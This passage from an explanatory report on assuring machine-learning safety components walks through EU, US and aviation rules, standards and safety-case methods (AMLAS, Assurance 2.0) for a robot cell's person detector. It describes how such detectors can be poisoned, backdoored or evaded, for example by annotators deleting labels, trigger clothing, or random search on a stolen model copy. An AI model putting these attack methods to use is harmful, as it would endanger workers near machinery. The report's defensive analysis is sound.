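The AI Act contains the clearest legal duty. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Act turns some ethical principles into binding requirements for "high-risk" systems. Many AI components that protect people fall into this category. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

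The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate" in either place. Another article requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they choose in advance. A provider could test accuracy thoroughly and resistance to attacks only lightly, but would then have to persuade an assessor that this was appropriate.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the supporting standards were late. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

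Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the standards will set out how providers can comply. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, names data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. Authorities presume that a product that follows such a standard meets the corresponding legal requirements, but only once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal, so following a draft does not create this presumption.

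Two provisions in the amended Act could weaken the duty. First, a product that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only as far as its declaration of conformity covers those requirements. A general security assessment could easily focus on passwords and software flaws and overlook the training data, so the strength of the duty depends largely on how strictly assessors read that condition.

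Second, a manufacturer that sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline may keep selling it, as long as the design does not change significantly. In 2030, a hospital could therefore buy a new device whose maker never had to comply with Article 15. The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to avoid design changes, including some that would make the device harder to attack.

### Machinery and aircraft in Europe

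The robot cell falls under different rules, because the July amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that manufacturers will no longer need separate assessments under two laws. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

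The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard, where appropriate to the risks. It does not mention poisoned data, but a manufacturer could hardly call poisoning unforeseeable, because the AI Act names it. An outside body must also assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a detector that stops learning before installation.

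Here too, an independent safeguard can change what the law requires. Under the amended AI Act, a system used only to improve performance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. If the light curtain reliably stops the arm, the builders might be able to show that a failure of the detector would endanger nobody. In that case, the new machinery requirements would probably not apply to the detector.

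Aviation also has its own rules, and EU law now requires the European Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components in aviation. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to identify security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to AI, then document their defences and verify that these work. The paper defines poisoning and evasion attacks. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for consultation. Neither document binds aircraft manufacturers, but both indicate what manufacturers may have to prove later.

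### Medical devices in the United States

US law requires makers of connected medical devices to show reasonable assurance of cybersecurity before sale and to supply a software bill of materials. The FDA's guidance explains how to comply but is not binding. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats that manufacturers should address. The FDA also reviews plans for model changes in advance, and these plans add checks on later versions.

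The FDA wants manufacturers to assess security risks separately from safety risks. Past failures are little help in predicting how often somebody will attack, so the agency asks manufacturers to assess how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness instead of how probable an attack is. If a security risk could harm a patient, the manufacturer also has to include it in the safety assessment.

### The requirements compared

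| Document | Names poisoned data | Requires a test | Sets a threshold for attacks | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Yes | No, only advises | No | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, in preparation | Scope mentions security threats in general | Not while in draft | Not while in draft | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not in its scope statement | Yes, of safety | No | No |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | No | Yes, of security | No | No, unless a contract requires it |
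| UN Regulation 155 | No | Yes, of security measures | No | Yes, in countries that apply it |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes | Yes, before release | No | No |
| prEN 18282, draft | Yes | Not while in draft | Not while in draft | No |
| NIST taxonomy | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, but not specifically with attacks | No, providers choose their own metrics | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
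| EU Machinery Regulation | No, but covers foreseeable malicious attempts | Conformity assessment | No | Yes, from January 2027 |
| FDA guidance | Yes, in the 2025 draft on AI | Recommends security testing | No | No, but the law behind it is |
| EASA concept paper | Yes | Asks applicants to verify defences | No | No |

A builder of the robot cell could therefore comply with every binding rule in force in December 2026 without testing the detector with a manipulated picture.

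### Who judges the attacker and who judges the harm

Safety documents tend to leave defense against attacks to security specialists. A note in TR 5469 limits the report to keeping a system safe during an AI-specific attack and excludes how to control the attack itself. The new edition of IEC 61508 takes a similar approach after the hazard analysis.

Security documents, in turn, rely on safety specialists. ISO/SAE 21434 grades possible injuries from negligible to severe, using a scale taken from the car industry's functional safety standard. Someone with safety expertise has to decide which grade applies if a car fails to detect a cyclist. The ETSI standard has no method for judging injuries.

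Safety and security levels measure different things, even when they share a number. Safety integrity level 2 limits how often a function may fail dangerously. Security level 2 in IEC 62443, the series that defines zones and conduits, means protection against a deliberate attacker with simple means and few resources. Even if the robot cell reached level 2 on both scales, nobody could calculate from those levels how often an attack would injure a worker.

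The division is reasonable because few people can both calculate the stopping distance of a robot arm and search a neural network for a backdoor, and because the two fields change at different speeds. IEC published the second edition of its basic safety standard in 2010 and was still voting on part of the third in November 2026. NIST published new editions of its taxonomy in January 2024 and March 2025. If a safety standard prescribed particular defences, manufacturers might have to keep using them for years after attackers had learned to defeat them. TR 5469 illustrates the danger, since some of the defences it lists had already failed when it came out.

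However, both assessments can miss a danger even when the security assessor and the safety engineer follow their own procedures. For example, if somebody copies the detector's test report, the security assessor might treat this as a loss of confidentiality that injures nobody and give it a low priority. The safety engineer would recognise that the report shows the lighting in which the detector misses people, but never hears of the theft.

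Separate standards therefore need a rule for passing findings between the safety and security teams, and the FDA's rule is a useful model. It lets specialists use their own methods but requires the safety assessment to cover any security risk that could hurt a patient. Under such a rule, the robot cell's safety engineer would have to review every security finding about the detector, including thefts that seem harmless.

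Even then, somebody has to decide what to do when security and safety conflict. TR 5469 notes that the properties that make a system resist attack can contradict those that make it functionally safe. It leaves this conflict to "a higher level of system suitability considerations", but doesn't say who should carry them out. In a large company, that might be a chief engineer with advisers from both fields. A small manufacturer may have nobody but the owner, who would have to decide whether a filter that stops some attacks is worth a slower response whenever someone enters the cell.

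## Whether a safety case can account for a deliberate attacker

The owner deciding about the filter can work out how much closer a person gets to the arm during the delay it causes. To weigh that against the protection the filter gives, the owner would also need to know how often someone will attack the cell. Nobody can measure that the way engineers measure how often relays fail.

### Why attacks have no stable rate

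Safety integrity level 2 allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Suppose the builders expect one attempted attack on the robot cell every ten years, or about 88,000 hours. Attacks alone would stay within the limit if no more than about one attempt in 11 succeeded. If the factory announces job cuts, or somebody posts a pattern online for a jacket that confuses the AI component, attempts might rise to one a month. Staying within the limit would then require that no more than about one attempt in 1,400 succeed, even though the cell itself has not changed.

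The rate also depends on the defence. Suppose raising the threshold works 90% of the time and wearing the jacket works 25% of the time. If the builders lock the threshold so well that raising it works only 5% of the time, a determined attacker will use the jacket instead, and the chance of success falls only to 25%.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) reviews game-theoretic models of the conflict between attacker and defender, and discusses the benefits of a Bayesian alternative called adversarial risk analysis. The defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and uses them to work out which attack to expect. This could help the builders choose between two defences. But the probabilities are largely guesses, so it would be misleading to add the result to a failure rate that engineers have measured on thousands of relays.

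### What an error rate of 0.1% leaves out

Testing the detector doesn't solve the problem either. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* defines a model's probability of failure as

the sum, over all inputs x, of w(x) × P(x)

where w(x) is 1 if the model gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and P(x) is the probability that x occurs. A model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so w(x) is fixed. The only randomness is in which inputs occur, and an attacker can choose those.

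Suppose the detector misses ten people in 10,000 test images, an error rate of 0.1%. An attacker with a copy of the detector tries similar pictures at random. After n pictures, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 pictures and more than 99% for 5,000. At 50 milliseconds each, 5,000 pictures take about four minutes. If the attacker can then recreate one of the missed scenes in front of the camera, the detector's error rate under attack is close to 100%.

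Two detectors can both miss 10 people in 10,000, or 0.1%, and still differ in how useful those misses are to an attacker. In one, the missed people may have nothing in common, and each miss may depend on an exact combination of blur and shadow that an attacker cannot recreate. In the other, all ten may be holding a white board in front of their chest, which an attacker can copy. The builders should therefore look at what the misses have in common as well as how many there are.

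Similarly, a figure for resistance to attack means little unless the testers state which attack they used. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a guard for language models let through 3% of attacks of one kind and 19% of another.

A safety case is still possible without a known attack rate, since engineers have no failure rate for design errors either. Builders can grade the attacks a system has to withstand rather than predict how often attacks will happen.

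### Rating the attack or the attacker

One way for a safety case to account for a deliberate attacker is to rate attacks by how feasible they are, as carmakers do. In the robot cell, the builders would rate raising the detector's threshold as highly feasible. Deleting the boxes around people with a particular emblem in the training images requires an annotator's account and some patience, so its feasibility might be medium. Designing a jacket that hides its wearer from the detector could take an expert several weeks and a copy of the detector, so its feasibility would be low. All three attacks could cause the same injury, so the builders would deal with the threshold first because it is the most feasible.

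These classes rank attacks by ease, which requires no forecast, but an easy attack is not necessarily a likely one. Anyone can switch off the workshop lights, but few people would do so to hurt a colleague. The ratings also go out of date, because once someone publishes a working jacket pattern, the next attacker only needs to print it.

Builders can also grade the attacker by capability. Bloomfield and colleagues use five levels in a paper on smart devices such as relays and radiation monitors. The examples from the robot cell show how these levels might apply here.

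| Level | Attacker | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has no access to the system and may use programs written by others | Floods the factory network with requests |
| B | Has physical access but no special training | Plugs in a maintenance console and raises the threshold |
| C | Knows the basics of security and uses standard tools and public information | Looks up the controller's default password in its manual |
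| D | Is an expert with customised tools, inside information and equipment for trials | Designs a jacket on a stolen copy of the detector |
| E | Is an expert who can also build large test rigs, coordinate attacks and influence expert insiders | Has a developer plant a backdoor and uses it while a safeguard is off for maintenance |

The builders then state the highest level they have designed for. The security levels in IEC 62443 also depend on the attacker's means and resources. Bloomfield and colleagues expect government agencies to advise on which attackers to assume. That may work for a nuclear plant, but a small manufacturer of robot cells probably has to decide for itself.

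The scale fits learned components imperfectly. A resentful annotator who knows nothing about security and never goes near the factory can do more harm than many attackers at level C. An expert can also give the finished jacket to someone with no skill. The builders should therefore record who can reach the training data separately from how skilled those people are.

### Conditional claims and limits on harm

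A safety case can also make a claim that depends on a stated condition. The builders might claim that no annotator's sabotage will affect the detector, provided that nobody outside a group of five can alter the training data after the labels have been checked. Security specialists can then test the condition. In a comparable example for advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024), a developer assumes that outsiders will not steal its model, and independent auditors test the assumption by attacking the developer's security.

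If the auditors manage to change a single image in the robot cell's training data, the builders know their claim no longer holds. But builders can choose a condition that makes their work too easy, such as "provided that nobody attacks the cell". A condition is useful only if somebody can check it and the system does something safe when the condition isn't met. For example, the cell's computer could keep the arm from starting if the detector's signature doesn't match.

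The builders don't need to predict attacks if they limit the harm the arm can do. If its gearing restricts it to 0.25 metres per second, it takes at least four seconds to cover a metre, whatever an attacker does to the software. Most people could step aside in that time, though someone already pinned by the arm could not. An alarm alone would be less useful because, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, detecting an attack prevents harm only if there is still time to intervene and a feasible way to do so.

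Suppose the builders install the light curtain and assume that the detector never stops the arm. If people enter the cell 20 times a day, the curtain can fail in no more than about one of 830,000 entries to meet level 2. Engineers can calculate whether it meets this limit from the failure rates of its parts. Under the builders' assumption, they don't need to know how often someone attacks the detector. The builders still have to consider someone who tampers with the curtain.

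### What AMLAS provides

Builders who do rely on the detector need a more detailed argument. The best-known method for learned components is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template of linked claims, and builders fill in the details and evidence for their own system.

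Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the example of a car that must detect stop signs. They require the detector to find the sign in 95% of pictures taken within 80 metres of it. They translate this into a minimum score for the model, which it must reach in rain, fog and glare, and when signs are damaged. The training data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Their pictures come from Germany, for example, so somebody has to remove signs that British drivers never see.

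Poisoned data could meet these criteria fairly well. Suppose an annotator deletes the boxes in 50 of the robot cell's 50,000 images. All the images still come from the right workshop and cover the same conditions, and 99.9% have correct labels. To check accuracy, Hawkins and colleagues suggest having several people agree on each label, having experts review a sample, and using diverse sources. Requiring agreement would also hinder a single dishonest annotator, but reviewing a sample could easily miss the 50 images.

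AMLAS does allow for attacks. The 2021 guidance requires builders to record possible erroneous inputs and design the system to tolerate them, and it lists "adversarial behaviours" as one possible source. It also requires builders to hide the verification data from the developers. Paterson and colleagues want testers to collect this data with an "adversarial mindset", but their examples are natural difficulties, such as a sign partly hidden in fog. Builders worried about poisoning could add integrity as a fifth criterion for the data and provide evidence that nobody has changed it without authorisation.

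*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It replaces the training data set with a training plan, which may include a simulator, and keeps the same four criteria. The simulator then needs protection too. If an attacker removed the penalty for collisions, the model could learn to ignore obstacles.

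### What Assurance 2.0 adds

AMLAS helps builders collect evidence, whereas *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) is a stricter way of judging whether the evidence supports the claim. Builders search for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong, and must answer each one, change the system, or openly accept the remaining doubt. They can also write a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false. The method isn't specific to security, but looking for defeaters is close to what an attacker does.

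*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives an example of a defeater that involves an attacker. A monitor may switch a machine to a restricted mode when the model's confidence leaves its normal range, so an attacker could design inputs that force the switch and put the machine out of service.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe is

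(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true. The result is near 1 for strong evidence and near 0 for useless evidence. Suppose the claim is that the detector has no backdoor, and the evidence is that it passed an ordinary test. A clean detector might pass 95% of the time and one with a backdoor 94% of the time, which gives about 0.005. Now suppose the claim is that nobody has altered the labels since the builders signed them, and the evidence is that every signature still matches. If that would happen 99% of the time with unaltered labels and 5% of the time with altered ones, the result is about 0.9.

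Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on such judgements, and consider "low", "medium" and "high" good enough.

### An argument about poisoned data

Suppose the builders have added the light curtain and want to claim that poisoned data will not stop the detector from detecting a person. They write down four supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
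|---|---|---|
| Access: only five named people can change the images, labels or model, and every change leaves a record | Access list, signed versions, and a week in which outside testers tried and failed to change an image | One of the five may be dishonest, or an intruder may steal their password |
| Origin: the builders know where every image, label and ready-made model came from | Their own photographs, two independent annotators for each image, and the publisher's hash of the pretrained model | The publisher's model may already have contained a backdoor |
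| Testing: the detector detects people in every situation on the builders' list, including with the clothing and objects found in the workshop | Results from a separate team that took and labelled its own pictures | The trigger may not be on the list |
| Fallback: if the detector misses someone, the light curtain stops the arm in time | Wiring diagram, measured stopping time and a monthly test | Somebody may have bypassed the curtain |

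A trigger that combines two items is much harder to find by testing. If the workshop contains 200 kinds of clothing and objects, testing each with 20 pictures takes 4,000 pictures, which a small team can manage. Testing all 19,900 pairs the same way would take almost 400,000.

A reviewer who follows Assurance 2.0 would also notice that the supporting claims don't guarantee the main claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to do so, if necessary with an extra "side claim" that nothing is missing. The fourth claim cannot support the main one, because the light curtain does not help the detector to detect anyone. The other three cannot guarantee the main claim, because the pretrained model may contain a backdoor that the tests missed.

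The builders should therefore change the main claim to say that poisoned data will not keep the arm moving when someone comes within its reach. The argument now depends mainly on the fallback, and if the other three claims hold, the cell will need it less often. Without the curtain, the builders could justifiably claim only that poisoned data will not make the detector miss anyone, provided that the five people are honest, the pretrained model was clean and no trigger escaped the tests.

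The safety case does not yet address a countercase in which the pretrained model has a backdoor and a technician bypasses the curtain to repair it, then forgets to reconnect it. Someone wearing the trigger could then walk up to a moving arm. The builders can wire the arm so that it cannot run at full speed while the curtain is bypassed.

The evidence may also be false. Bloomfield and colleagues want an explicit claim that it is trustworthy, because somebody could falsify or withhold a result. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that attackers may manipulate logs or overwhelm reviewers with plausible changes. In the robot cell, somebody outside the group of five should therefore keep the record of changes.

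### False comfort

Critics can object that a table like this gives false comfort. The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and a manager may read the evidence and skip the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that confirmation bias is a natural concern and that outside reviewers tend to arrive near the end. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles based on Assurance 2.0* that engineers sometimes draw up the argument to document decisions they have already made.

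A numerical score can make this worse. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that shows how many defeaters have been resolved out of the total. Resolving nine of ten does little to show that a cell is safe if the tenth is a possible backdoor and the cell has no light curtain, yet the score makes the case look nearly finished.

Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument lets readers challenge its assumptions. For example, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a hypothetical argument that an AI system will not cause serious harm through new kinds of cyberattack. One step relies on the assumption that such attacks would do no more than a billion dollars of damage in a week, because no earlier novel attack had done more. With that assumption written down, a reader can ask whether attacks that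 use AI would resemble earlier ones. The paper concludes that unresolved defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) leave the argument incomplete.

This reply is convincing, but it depends on someone actually challenging the argument. Chen and colleagues still count confirmation bias and the handling of remaining doubts among the weaknesses of Assurance 2.0. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating AMLAS in case studies. There is not yet evidence that either method prevents accidents caused by attacks.

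Inviting challenge also creates a risk, because a list of remaining doubts can help an attacker as much as a leaked test report. The builders can limit this risk by showing the full case only to a few outsiders under a confidentiality agreement and paying them to find defeaters. Those reviewers need the authority to delay the cell's release. Otherwise, the owner can accept every doubt they raise as tolerable and release the cell anyway.
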